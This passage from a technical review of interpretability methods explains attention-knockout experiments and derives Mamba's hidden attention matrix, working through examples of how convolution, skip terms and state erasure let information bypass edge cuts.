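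The most careful controls come from a study of Laya, a much smaller model with 421 million parameters. Laya is a classifier that takes a text, a question and a list of options, then picks an option without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes its score at a marker token placed before them. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) asked where the model reads the names. They moved each name to another option's description, so that the two disagreed, and counted how often the model followed the name. Their fine-tuned version of Laya did so on 66.9% of 320 items.

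They defined eight types of edge and cut one type at a time, in four-layer windows of the 28-layer model. In layers 14 to 17, cutting the edges from each marker to its option's name reduced the rate from 66.9% to 16.2%, while cutting the edges from each marker to its description raised it to 86.2%. Cutting any of the other six types changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any window. The size of the cut can't explain the result, because some of these six control cuts were far larger than either of the first two. The text made up 38.5% of the tokens, while an option's name and description together made up 2.5%.

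Khan and colleagues report that nine of their twelve predictions failed, including the prediction that the model would read names in the first third of the network. On two sets of options that they had not used to select components, the same cut reduced the rate from 75.0% to 19.4%. However, all the test items are synthetic, and the results come from a single family of models.

When names and descriptions agreed, the cut lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions from a larger set of items, the same cut lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. The names had carried usable information, but the descriptions had made up for its loss, so the first result alone would have made the name edges look useless. Similarly, one control cut blocked the markers from reading the text in every layer without reducing accuracy, even though the model needs the text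 to answer. The text's content must reach the markers through other positions, probably the words of the options.

The method also helped explain the effect of a change in training. Another version of Laya, trained on items with randomised names, followed the name on only 11.2% of the items. This rose to 55.9% when Khan and colleagues cut the description edges in layers 14 to 17. The model could still use the names, but the descriptions now had more influence on its output.

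### How the design changes the claim

The studies differ in four main ways:

| Study | Reading positions | Layers cut at once | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Last position | Six | Probability of the answer | None reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Last position | A window, or every layer above a chosen one | Accuracy between two answers | No matched cut, but a second method |
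| Shi and colleagues | All actions, or all images and text | One, three, five, seven or all | Tasks completed | Smaller cuts |
| Khan and colleagues | All markers, or all words of the options | One, four or all | Share of choices that follow the name | Other edge types in the same layers |

Cutting edges only in the last position's row leaves the rest of the prompt's processing intact. If performance then drops, the last position needs to read something directly, even though information can still reach it through other positions. Cutting many rows blocks some of these indirect routes but disturbs more of the computation. For instance, when π0.5 fails after the prefill cut, the cause could be the missing exchange of information, the damaged text vectors, or both.

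The number of layers cut involves a similar trade-off. In Laya, cutting the name edges in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of following the name by 41 points. Cutting them in layers 14 to 17 lowered it by 51 points, and cutting them in all 28 layers lowered it by 63. Cutting all layers best measures how much the model depends on reading names directly at any depth, but it doesn't show which layers matter. Cutting a window of layers shows this roughly. Lu and colleagues used six-layer windows, so the range they report, layers 10 to 20, could be off by two or three layers at either end. Wide windows can also hide effects that cancel. Zhou and colleagues found harm near layer 14 and a benefit near layer 17, and a single window covering both might have shown very little.

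In their windowed experiment, Zhou and colleagues also kept the attention weights in all other layers at their original values, so later heads could not shift their attention in response to the cut. This brings the result closer to what the path contributes in an ordinary run. The other three studies let the later layers respond, which tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the path.

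The choice of measure affects how large an effect looks. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss a shift in the answers' probabilities. Task success is even harder to interpret, because a robot makes many movements in a row and small errors can add up. A success rate of zero shows that π0.5 needs to read the images to finish its tasks, but its individual movements may have been only slightly wrong.

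## Writing a Mamba layer as an attention-like matrix

Mamba keeps a fixed-size state, updates it at each token and computes its output from the updated state. Unlike a transformer, it computes no mixing matrix that a researcher could edit. But the update is simple enough that one can calculate how much each earlier position contributes to each output. These contributions form the matrix M, and knockout experiments on Mamba set entries of M to zero. M describes only part of a Mamba layer, so this section first describes the whole layer.

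### The Mamba block

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built a language model from a single kind of layer, the Mamba block, which takes the place of both attention and the MLP. At each position, the block works as follows:

1. An input projection turns the vector from the residual stream into two longer vectors, x and z. In Gu and Dao's models, each has twice as many entries as the original. Each entry is a channel.
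2. A short convolution replaces x with a weighted sum of x at the current position and at the few positions before it, separately in each channel.
3. The SiLU function multiplies each entry v by sigmoid(v), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with v. Large positive entries pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones shrink almost to zero. The result is u.
4. The selective SSM combines u at the current position with u at all earlier positions and outputs y.
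5. The gate multiplies each channel of y by SiLU(z) at the same position.
6. An output projection returns the result to the original length, and the block adds it to the stream.

The convolution reaches back just a few tokens, so within a layer, anything from further back has to come through the SSM.

Two Mamba layers have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so Gu and Dao use two Mamba layers where a transformer would have one. By parameter count, a window of ten Mamba layers is therefore closer to a window of five transformer layers.

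### What B, C and Δ do

The SSM processes each channel separately. The input of a channel at position t is a single number, u(t), and its state h(t) is a short list of numbers, often 16. For a state with only one number, the SSM computes:

h(t) = Ā(t) × h(t−1) + B̄(t) × u(t)

y(t) = C(t) × h(t)

Ā(t) is the fraction of the old state that survives the update, B̄(t) is the strength with which the current input enters the state, and C(t) is the weight with which the output reads the state. The first two depend on the step size Δ(t):

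Ā(t) = exp(Δ(t) × A)

B̄(t) = Δ(t) × B(t)

A is a learned negative number that stays the same for every token. Since Δ(t) is always positive, Ā(t) lies between 0 and 1. The larger Δ(t) is, the more of the old state the layer erases and the more strongly it writes the current token. For example, if A is −1 and every token has a Δ of 0.1, the state loses half its content in about 7 tokens. With a Δ of 0.001, this takes about 700 tokens. Gu and Dao initialise a bias so that Δ starts roughly between these two values. They also set the starting values of A to −1, −2, −3 and so on, so the numbers in a state fade at different rates.

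(Gu and Dao give a slightly more complicated formula for B̄. When A is −1, it replaces the factor Δ with 1 − exp(−Δ), which is 0.095 for a Δ of 0.1 and 0.63 for a Δ of 1. The papers that derive the matrix mostly use the simpler version.)

The SSM is selective because B, C and Δ depend on the token. Learned projections compute them from u(t), using all channels at that position. All channels share B(t) and C(t), but each has its own A and Δ(t). In earlier SSMs, B, C and Δ were the same for every token, so how much one position contributed to another depended only on the distance between them. Gu and Dao tested the difference on a synthetic task in which the model must copy certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. A Mamba-style network with a fixed SSM reached 56.4% accuracy, and one with a selective SSM reached 99.8%.

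### From the recurrence to the matrix

The state is zero before the first token. Applying the update three times gives:

h(1) = B̄(1)u(1)

h(2) = Ā(2)B̄(1)u(1) + B̄(2)u(2)

h(3) = Ā(3)Ā(2)B̄(1)u(1) + Ā(3)B̄(2)u(2) + B̄(3)u(3)

Each input enters the state once, and every later update multiplies it by another Ā. Multiplying h(3) by C(3) gives y(3) as a weighted sum of u(1), u(2) and u(3). The same pattern holds at any length, so for k no greater than q:

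M(q,k) = C(q) × [Ā(k+1) × … × Ā(q)] × B̄(k)

The product in brackets starts at k+1 because a token's Ā multiplies the previous state, not the token's own input. On the diagonal, where k equals q, the product has no factors and equals 1.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, call the result a hidden attention matrix. Substituting the exponential for Ā shows what controls the decay:

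M(q,k) = C(q) × exp(A × S) × Δ(k) × B(k), where S = Δ(k+1) + … + Δ(q)

How much older content fades therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes of the tokens between the two positions, not on the number of tokens. A must stay inside the exponential to produce this fading. The preprint (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) prints A outside the exponential in one step of the derivation, which would make the weight grow with distance. The 2025 version corrects this.

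In an actual Mamba layer, the state has several numbers, each with its own A, B and C. Because the numbers don't interact during the update, we can apply the formula to each and add the results.

### A three-token example

Take the first three words of "Beats Music is owned by" and a channel with a one-number state and A = −1. Suppose the model computes these values:

| Position | Δ | B | C | Ā = exp(−Δ) | B̄ = Δ × B |
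|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Beats" | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.607 | 1 |
| 2, "Music" | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.368 | 3 |
| 3, "is" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.1 |

The weight with which "is" reads from "Beats" is M(3,1) = 0.5 × 0.368 × 0.905 × 1 = 0.166. The full matrix is:

| Reading position | From "Beats" | From "Music" | From "is" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Beats" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Music" | −0.368 | −3 | 0 | −3.368 |
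| "is" | 0.166 | 1.357 | 0.05 | 1.574 |

To check it, let the inputs u be 2, 1 and 4. The recurrence gives states of 2, 3.736 and 3.780, so y(3) is 0.5 × 3.780 = 1.89. Row 3 of the matrix gives 0.166 × 2 + 1.357 × 1 + 0.05 × 4, which is also 1.89.

The value 0.607 does not appear in the matrix because "Beats" has no earlier state to erase. The step size of "Music", by contrast, both increases the weight on "Music" itself and reduces what later positions can read from "Beats".

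### How the matrix differs from softmax attention

Unlike softmax weights, the entries of Mamba's matrix can have either sign, and a row can have any sum. Setting M(3,1) to zero therefore removes M(3,1) × u(1) from y(3) and leaves the rest of the row unchanged, like zeroing a transformer's attention weight after the softmax. Mamba also lacks the usual reason for an attention sink, because a channel's output can be small when no input is useful. Sinks are still possible in Mamba, but they are a less obvious concern.

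A transformer's score for an edge depends on the two positions it connects, but in Mamba the weight also depends on the step sizes of every token in between. Weights can rise with distance despite this decay. Suppose a state has two numbers, with A values of −1 and −2, whose terms start with equal size and opposite signs. The terms cancel at first, but the second fades faster as S grows, so their sum rises to a quarter of either term's initial size before fading too.

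Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer, because each channel has its own. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model with 384 Mamba channels per layer to one with 3 attention heads per layer. A Mamba language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, or 98,304 matrices, compared with 144 in the smallest GPT-2. The matrices within a layer aren't independent, because the channels share B and C and their matrices differ only through A and Δ.

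Ali and colleagues average over the channels to draw a single map for each layer. Positive and negative entries can cancel in the average, so a spot on the map may look pale even when individual channels have strong edges there.

### Mamba-2 and linear attention

Dao and Gu simplified the SSM in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) and called the new model Mamba-2. All the numbers in a state fade at the same rate, so a single decay factor a(t) replaces the separate values of Ā(t). Mamba-2 also groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and all channels in a head share one matrix. In these terms, the original Mamba has one channel per head.

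With only one decay factor, the decay no longer has to stay inside the sum over the state:

M(q,k) = [a(k+1) × … × a(q)] × Δ(k) × (C(q) · B(k))

The dot product C(q) · B(k) has the same form as query(q) · key(k) in attention, and u(k) corresponds to the value. If every a(t) were 1, this would be linear attention, an older variant of attention without the softmax. Dao and Gu write the whole matrix as M = L ∘ CBᵀ, where ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication, L contains the products of decay factors, and B already includes Δ. L acts like a transformer's mask, but it also shrinks the weights on earlier positions.

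The example above also fits this form because its state is a single number. The third row of its matrix is the decay factors 0.333, 0.905 and 1 multiplied by the dot products 0.5, 1.5 and 0.05, respectively.

The equivalence with masked linear attention is exact, so the recurrence and the matrix compute the same output. Despite the paper's title, the equivalence doesn't extend to softmax attention. The shared decay can shrink an entry but can't change its sign, which depends only on C(q) and B(k), so the matrix is easier to interpret than the original Mamba's.

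Mamba-2 also adds a normalisation step after the gate, which divides the vector by a measure of its own size. Removing a large contribution in a knockout experiment changes that size, so the remaining contributions can grow or shrink even though their weights in M stay the same.

### What the matrix leaves out

M covers the computation from u, after the convolution and the SiLU, to y, before the gate. It leaves out the skip term D × u(q), which Mamba adds to the output of the SSM, where D is a learned constant for each channel. M is exact for the part it covers, but its columns correspond to blends of neighbouring tokens because of the convolution, and its output is not the final output of the layer.

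The convolution can make a large difference. Suppose that, in the three-token example, it mixes 0.8 of each position with 0.2 of the one before. Ignoring the SiLU for now, "Beats" then reaches "is" with weight 0.166 × 0.8 through column 1 and 1.357 × 0.2 through column 2, the column for "Music". The total is 0.405 instead of 0.166, and two thirds of it comes through column 2. Setting only M(3,1) to zero doesn't remove that part.

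Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the matrix to cover the convolution and the gate. For each channel, they multiply four matrices:

H = gate × M × sigmoid × convolution

The convolution matrix contains the filter weights, as in the example. The gate and sigmoid matrices are diagonal, so they only rescale each position.

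They handle the SiLU by writing it as v × sigmoid(v) and treating sigmoid(v) as a fixed multiplier for a given prompt. H then gives the correct total, apart from the skip term and biases, which their equations leave out. But sigmoid(v) depends on all the tokens that the convolution has blended, so changing one of them would change the multiplier too. This means we can't use an entry of H to predict what would happen without that token. The same is true of M, because B, C and Δ also depend on the tokens.

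An experiment on an image classifier with Mamba layers tested whether the extra parts help. It used each matrix to rank the pixels by relevance, then blacked them out, starting with the most relevant. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster, giving a lower area under the accuracy curve. The area was 13.3 with H and 17.3 with M alone. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, where a higher area is better, H scored 47.7 and M scored 34.0.

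They also left out one part at a time and measured how well the resulting maps matched the outlines of objects. The full method scored 62.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The score fell to 50.6 without the convolution and to 55.8 without the gate, but was almost unchanged without the SiLU, at 62.4. This is good evidence that M alone misses important parts of the layer, but it is less informative about language models, where one blurred token can change the meaning of a map more than one blurred image patch.

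In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) calculate the vector that each token contributes to the layer's output, including the skip term, the gate and the output projection. They can then combine the channels by taking that vector's length, instead of averaging the channels' weights, which may cancel.

The SiLU is an obstacle because it isn't additive. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution, the SiLU of their sum is 1.76, while the SiLUs of the separate contributions add up to 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso use the separate values as an approximation. The approximation works worst when contributions cancel. For contributions of 2 and −2, the SiLU of the sum is 0, but the separate values add up to 1.52. Wolf and colleagues' method would divide the correct total of 0 into 1 for the first token and −1 for the second.

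| Part of the layer | Ali and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues | Pitorro and Treviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | Left out | Included | Included |
| SiLU after the convolution | Left out | Multiplier taken from the actual run | Applied to each token's share separately |
| Skip term | Left out | Left out | Added to the diagonal |
| Gate | Left out | Included | Included |
| Output projection | Left out | Left out | Included |

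Pitorro and Treviso measured the average error of their approximation in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. It was 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. The absolute error therefore grows with depth, but it is hard to tell how large it is relative to the outputs without knowing their size. After further training without the SiLU, the error fell to zero and translation quality barely changed (83.3 on a standard score, compared with 83.4). The matrix is then exact, but it describes the retrained model rather than the one a researcher set out to study.

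They also trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend mainly on its original or a close neighbour. On a measure of how well a map recovers this pattern, their method scored 0.86 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. For the original Mamba, the scores were 0.41 and 0.36. Part of the gain may come from measuring whole vectors instead of weights, as contribution measures do in transformers. The test assumes that the models copy in the expected way, which the researchers didn't check by intervening.

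(Anyone implementing the method should check the indices. If the filter covers w positions, token k enters the SSM at positions k to k+w−1, but the printed formula uses k+1 to k+w.)

### The cost of forming the matrix

For a text of L tokens, M has L × L entries per channel, so doubling the text's length quadruples the number of entries. In the 370-million-parameter model above, a text of 1,000 tokens would need about 98 billion entries across all layers. At two bytes each, they would take up nearly 200 gigabytes, or half that without the zeros above the diagonal. The state holds about 1.6 million numbers if each channel has 16, and it doesn't grow with the text.

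Mamba is designed largely to avoid this work, so its fast implementations never form M. Gu and Dao's implementation loads Δ, A, B and C into the GPU's small, fast memory, runs the recurrence there and writes only the outputs back to main memory. During training, it recomputes the intermediate states instead of storing them. This makes the model faster, but it leaves researchers with no matrix to edit and no stored states to inspect.

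Dao and Gu's algorithm for Mamba-2 forms only small pieces of the matrix M. It divides the text into chunks, uses the matrix within each chunk and passes information between chunks through the state. With 1,024 tokens and chunks of 64, the pieces contain a sixteenth of the entries in the full matrix. An edge between tokens in different chunks has no entry in any piece, so editing the pieces alone can't cut that edge.

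Knockout experiments on short factual prompts need a manageable amount of memory. In the same model, a ten-token prompt needs about 10 million entries, which take up 20 megabytes. A researcher who cares only about the last position needs just one row. Ali and colleagues point out that each product of decay factors in a row differs from the next by a single factor. Reusing these products makes the computation for a row proportional to the length of the text.

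A researcher can make the cut without calculating any entries of M. Because y is a weighted sum of the inputs u, they can run the recurrence a second time with u set to zero at the source positions, keeping Δ, B and C from the first run. Replacing y at the reading positions with the output of this second run has the same effect as setting the chosen entries of M to zero.

All later positions read from the state, so changing it in a single run wouldn't do the same thing. In the three-token example, "Music" and "is" both read "Beats" and "Music" in the ratio of 0.123 to 1, because "is" gets all its information about the two words from the state at "Music". Setting only M(3,1) to zero breaks this ratio. Dao and Gu's analysis implies that no recurrence with a one-number state could produce the resulting matrix.

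## What still gets through when an entry of the Mamba matrix is set to zero

Setting M(q,k) to zero removes column k's contribution to the SSM's output at position q, but token k can still affect position q in the same layer by other routes. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to adapt attention knockout to Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers. They calculated column k's contribution and subtracted it, but the model could often still refer to token k from position q, both when it copied text and when it recalled facts.

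This was an initial test, and they give no success rate, so we don't know how much information got through. Their explanation is that the short convolution had already copied the token into neighbouring columns. Other studies of Mamba make this plausible, but the convolution isn't the only route. (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, later set single entries to zero despite the warning.)

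### Copies of the token in the next columns

The convolution in Mamba-2.8b covers four positions, so token k enters u(k), u(k+1), u(k+2) and u(k+3). In "Beats Music is owned by", columns 2 to 5 therefore all contain information from "Music". If a researcher sets M(5,2) to zero, that information can still reach "by" through the columns for "is", "owned" and "by" itself.

This complicates experiments that cut whole groups of tokens. Cutting the subject's columns leaves some information about the subject in the columns of the words that follow it, so cutting those words' columns also removes some information about the subject. Transformer layers don't have this problem, because they compute the value at each position from the vector at that position alone.

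The obvious remedy is to subtract token k's share from all four columns, but because the SiLU isn't additive, there is no single correct share. Take contributions of 2 and −2 again, the first from token k and the second from the token at the next position, so that the SiLU of the sum is 0. There are at least three ways to calculate what should remain without token k:

| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
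| Keep the multiplier from the actual run, as in the matrix H of Wolf and colleagues | −1 |
| Subtract the SiLU of token k's contribution, as Pitorro and Treviso would split it | −1.76 |
| Apply the SiLU again to the sum without token k | −0.24 |

The last value is what the layer would compute if token k had contributed nothing to the convolution. A researcher can therefore calculate the output with one token removed, even though the SiLU rules out dividing the output exactly among tokens.

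Even this would not remove all of token k's influence. Mamba also computes B, C and Δ from u, so token k helps determine how strongly the next three tokens enter the state and how later positions can read them from it.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show how much this can matter. They studied associative recall, a task in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats a key. After "A 6 B 3 C 7 B", for example, the model should answer "3". They trained a simplified Mamba with one layer, leaving out the gate, the decay and the SiLU. The trained weights closely matched a circuit that they had worked out in advance:

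1. The convolution puts the previous token next to the current one, so the input to the SSM at "3" contains both "B" and "3".
2. The SSM computes B(t) from the previous token, so it stores "3" under the address "B".
3. When "B" appears again, C(t) comes from the current token and matches that address, so the SSM retrieves "3".

In this circuit, the weight M(q,k) depends on whether the token before position k matches the token at q. The second "B" gets its answer through the column for "3", which has a large weight only because the convolution moved "B" there. Cutting the edge to the first "B" would have almost no effect, even though the model can't answer without that token. A simplified model with only an SSM and a convolution of length two achieved nearly perfect recall, but failed completely when Koren and colleagues removed the convolution.

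Larger Mamba models that keep the parts Koren and colleagues left out also use the convolution to move keys. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on a version of the task with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. To find where information about the key had gone, they corrupted the key in the prompt and restored the convolution's output at one position at a time. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved this information to the next key, two positions later. In a prompt that starts "A 2 C 3 F 9", information about "C" would be at "F", so cutting the columns for both "C" and "3" would not block this path.

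Mamba depends on the convolution more for some tasks than for others. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba could not learn associative recall without a convolution that reaches at least the previous token. They also built a task in which related tokens may be several positions apart. On that task, a Mamba model without convolutions still scored 93.4%, using its SSMs to move the information over two layers. The amount of information that leaks through the convolution can therefore differ between sets of prompts, so researchers have to measure it for the prompts they study.

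*Mamba-3*, a successor to the models discussed so far, blends neighbouring tokens inside the SSM itself. As *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) summarises it, each update takes in the current input and the previous one (B is left out here for simplicity):

h(t) = α(t) × h(t−1) + β(t) × x(t−1) + γ(t) × x(t)

According to *Mamba-3* (2026), this amounts to a convolution of size two on what enters the state. No SiLU separates this convolution from the state, so the complete matrix can include it exactly. Token k enters the state at its own position and again at the next one, but both contributions belong to column k. Setting M(q,k) to zero therefore removes both if the complete matrix has been calculated. Blocking only the update at position k would miss the second.

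### Names that move one position forward

The clearest evidence from a model trained on ordinary text comes from Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They tested a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters on prompts that name three people and then repeat two of the names. One prompt starts with "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct completion is "Lucas", the name that appears only once. The model got about 96% of such prompts right.

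To find the layers that move the relevant information between positions, they replaced the input to the convolution, at every position and in every layer, with values from a prompt with a different name. The SSM comes after the convolution, so this blocks both ways of passing the original name along within a layer. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 (counting from 0) was always the first layer they restored.

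In layer 39, the state's contents resembled what had entered it one position after each name. Either an earlier layer had moved the names forward, or layer 39's own convolution was doing so. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the parts of the convolution separately. At the position after the name, the part that reads the previous position mattered. If an earlier layer had moved the names, the part that reads the current position should have mattered instead. The convolution in layer 39 was therefore moving them.

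They confirmed this by changing the model's answer. For each name, they took the SSM's input one position after the name and averaged it over 50 to 100 prompts. They then edited this input by subtracting the average for the name in the prompt and adding the average for another name. This switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time, although the SSM's input at the name's own position stayed the same. The swap worked less well between a name's first and second appearance, so this input seems to contain more than the name.

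Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't cut any entries of M, but their results suggest that cutting the edge from the last position to "Isaac" in layer 39 would have little effect, because the SSM reads "Isaac" from the position of the comma after it. Cutting the edge to the comma should do more damage, and a researcher who didn't know that the convolution carries information about "Isaac" to that position might conclude that the model relies on punctuation.

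They also noticed that the part of the convolution that should read three positions back was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, so in this model a token can leak into only the next two columns. It would be worth checking the filter weights of any other Mamba model before assuming the same limit.

### How a token changes the weight of earlier ones

Token k also affects position q by erasing part of the state left by earlier tokens. The weight M(q,j) on an earlier position j includes the decay factors of all the tokens after j, up to and including q. For every j before k, these factors include Ā(k), and setting M(q,k) to zero does not remove it.

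In this example, the state is a single number and the input has three tokens. The tokens write 2, 3 and 1 into the state (each write is B̄ × u). Token 2 first multiplies the old state by 0.5, and token 3 first multiplies it by 0.8. C is 1 at position 3. The state is 2 after the first token, 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4 after the second, and 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 4.2 after the third. The table compares cutting the edge from position 3 to token 2 with skipping token 2, so that it neither writes nor erases anything.

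| | Share of write 1 that remains | Share of write 2 | Share of write 3 | Output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Edge (3,2) cut | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Token 2 skipped | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 |

Token 2 adds 2.4 to the output but also reduces token 1's contribution by 0.8. The cut removes only the addition, so it lowers the output by 2.4, while skipping token 2 removes both effects and lowers the output by only 1.6.

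The cut can also understate a token's effect. If token 1 had written −2 instead of 2, the intact output would be 2.6. Cutting token 2's edge would again lower it by 2.4, but skipping token 2 would lower it by 3.2. This kind of knockout can't detect a token whose only function is to clear the state. If token 2 had written nothing, cutting its edge would change nothing, although the token would still have halved what position 3 gets from token 1.

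For a state with one number, the relation between the two interventions is:

output after skipping token k = output after cutting its edge + (1 ÷ Ā(k) − 1) × E

Here E is what the tokens before k contribute to the intact output. In the example, E is 0.8 and its coefficient is 1, which accounts for the difference between 1.8 and 2.6.

Skipping a token in Mamba resembles masking it before the softmax in a transformer, since both change other weights in the row, but skipping changes only the weights on tokens before the skipped one.

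Cutting the edge is the better way to find out whether position q uses what token k wrote, while skipping the token is better for finding out what difference it makes to the SSM as a whole. But skipping has a serious drawback for tokens that erase a lot. If Ā(k) is 0.05, the factor in the formula is 19, so position q gets 20 times as much from the earlier tokens as usual. A wrong answer might then be due to this extra old information rather than the loss of token k.

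Setting a token's Δ to zero makes Ā equal to 1 and B̄ equal to 0, so the SSM skips that token. Two methods for extending Mamba to longer texts rely on this property. *DeciMamba* (2024) ranks tokens by Δ and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the SSM. *LongMamba* (2025) selects the channels with the longest memory and, in those channels, leaves the state unchanged at tokens whose Δ falls below a threshold.

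These methods show that skipping tokens is practical in a trained model. They are weaker evidence that skipping cleanly tests the model's reliance on a token, because both methods skip tokens with a small Δ, which already had little effect on the layer's state. A knockout experiment would often skip tokens with a large Δ.

### Cutting a position's edge to itself

Researchers often cut the last position's edge to itself as well as its edges to the subject and the relation. In Mamba, cutting the last position q's edge to itself means setting the diagonal entry M(q,q) to zero. The residual stream still carries the vector at q forward, as in a transformer, but in Mamba the position's own information also gets through inside the layer.

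The main route is the skip term D × u(q), which the layer adds to the output of the SSM. In the example from the previous section, M(3,3) is 0.05 and u(3) is 4, so "is" contributes 0.2 to its own output through the matrix. If D is 1, the skip term contributes another 4, so cutting the diagonal entry would remove less than 5% of what "is" contributes to its own output.

The skip term can also carry information from earlier tokens, because u(q) has already been through the convolution. With a filter that covers four positions, u at "by" in "Beats Music is owned by" contains some information from "Music". Even if a researcher set all of row 5 to zero, including the diagonal, that information would still reach "by" through the skip term.

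The layer computes the gate from the vector at q alone, so the gate can't bring in anything from another position that wasn't already in the stream at q. But it multiplies each channel of the output, and therefore controls how much a cut matters. If the gate for a channel is close to zero, cutting even a large entry of M in that channel changes almost nothing. Endy and colleagues correctly list the gate among the operations that work on each token independently and so fall outside what knockout can explain. They also list the convolution, which does not work on each token independently.

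### What each intervention removes

A researcher who wants to block token k more completely has several options:

| Intervention | What k writes at its own position | Copies of k in the next columns | What k erases | Positions affected in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set M(q,k) to zero | Removed | Kept | Still erased | Only q |
| Set the write at k to zero | Removed | Kept | Still erased | k and all later ones |
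| Set Δ(k) to zero | Removed | Kept | No longer erased | k and all later ones |
| Set M(q,k) to M(q,k+3) to zero | Removed | Removed, along with the neighbouring tokens | Still erased | Only q |
| Replace the convolution's input at k with its mean | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced with what an average input would erase | k and all later ones |

Zeroing the write is the same as setting all of column k to zero. This is easy to do in the recurrence, but it tests whether any later position needs the token's write, not whether q does. Setting Δ to zero also removes the erasure. Neither intervention removes the copies that the convolution makes.

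Cutting the next three columns as well would close the route through the neighbouring columns. This is a suggestion based on the width of the filter, not an established method. In a short prompt, it also removes much of the other context. To cut "by" off from "Beats" in the example, one would also have to cut "Music", "is" and "owned", which leaves "by" with only its own column. Less extra context is lost when a researcher cuts a long subject, because most of the extra columns already belong to the subject and only the three after it are new.

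If the wider cut does more damage than the single cut, the reason could be the copies of token k or the loss of the other three tokens. Cutting only the three neighbouring columns can't separate these explanations, since those columns contain both the copies and the other tokens. Cutting four adjacent columns elsewhere in a long prompt would be a fairer control. The wider cut also fails if q is within three positions of k, because the skip term at q then carries token k too.

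### Replacing the input with its mean

Sen Sharma and colleagues intervened before the convolution. They replaced its input at position k with that layer's average input over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The convolution and the SSM then work from an uninformative vector at position k. The neighbouring columns contain copies of the average instead of the token, and B, C and Δ change accordingly. The gate at position k stays the same because it doesn't pass through the convolution.

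They tested this in Mamba-2.8b on 700 facts from six relations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the city where a company is headquartered. They replaced the inputs for the subject tokens, the non-subject tokens or the last token of the prompt, in ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

Replacing the non-subject tokens lowered the probability most in the early-to-middle layers, by up to 50%. These tokens express the relation, so Sen Sharma and colleagues infer that these layers of Mamba pass information about the relation to later positions.

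The curve for the subject tokens has two valleys. The researchers attribute the one in the early layers to the model combining the words of the subject, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower", into a single representation. The other is at layers 43 to 48, where they think the SSM passes information about the subject to later positions.

When they replaced only the last subject token, the probability fell most around layers 20 and 21. Replacing it in very early layers did less harm, perhaps because later layers could compensate. They suggest that the model must have recognised the whole subject by layers 20 and 21 to retrieve facts about it. After layer 30, the curve followed the one for the full subject, but with a smaller effect. One reason may be that the last token isn't always the most informative, as "Eiffel" reveals more than "Tower".

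The second valley is the best supported of these findings, because the transplant experiment in the same study found a change at the same depth. Restoring a clean residual-stream state at the last subject token had a strong effect only up to about layer 46. At the last position of the prompt, the effect jumped to its maximum after layer 46. So the information the model needs for its answer seems to move from the subject to the end of the prompt at around layer 46.

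The valley at layers 20 and 21 is harder to interpret. Replacing the input at a position changes what later positions can read from it and, by changing C, what that position reads from earlier tokens. The damage could come from either change. The paper's explanation is mostly about what happens at the subject, so this part of the curve isn't clear evidence that information leaves the subject there.

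They also do not report a control with randomly chosen positions. Replacing the same tokens does much more harm at some depths than at others, which partly makes up for the missing control. General disruption could still account for part of each drop, especially in the early layers, because every later computation depends on them.

The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the replacement affects every later position, not just the last one. In "Beats Music is owned by", replacing "Music" changes what "is", "owned" and "by" all receive. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on information passing directly from the subject to "by", or on information passing first through one of the words in between. They therefore make no strong claims about a special role for the last position, which Geva and colleagues could examine directly in transformers.

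A researcher should be able to restrict the replacement to one reading position, q, by running the layer once as usual and once with the average input at k. They would then take the output of the convolution and SSM at q from the second run and all other outputs from the first. This form of path patching would cover the copies in the next columns, the erasure and the skip term, without dividing the SiLU's output among tokens. It would leave open only the routes through other positions over several layers.

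This, too, is a suggestion based on the equations, and it requires running each layer in the window twice. It also shares a drawback with setting M(q,k) to zero. All positions normally read from the same running state, but here q would read from a state with a different history from the one its neighbours read, so a drop in probability might partly reflect that mismatch. Repeating the procedure with an unimportant token in place of k would give an idea of how much the mismatch contributes.

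## What the Mamba knockout experiments found

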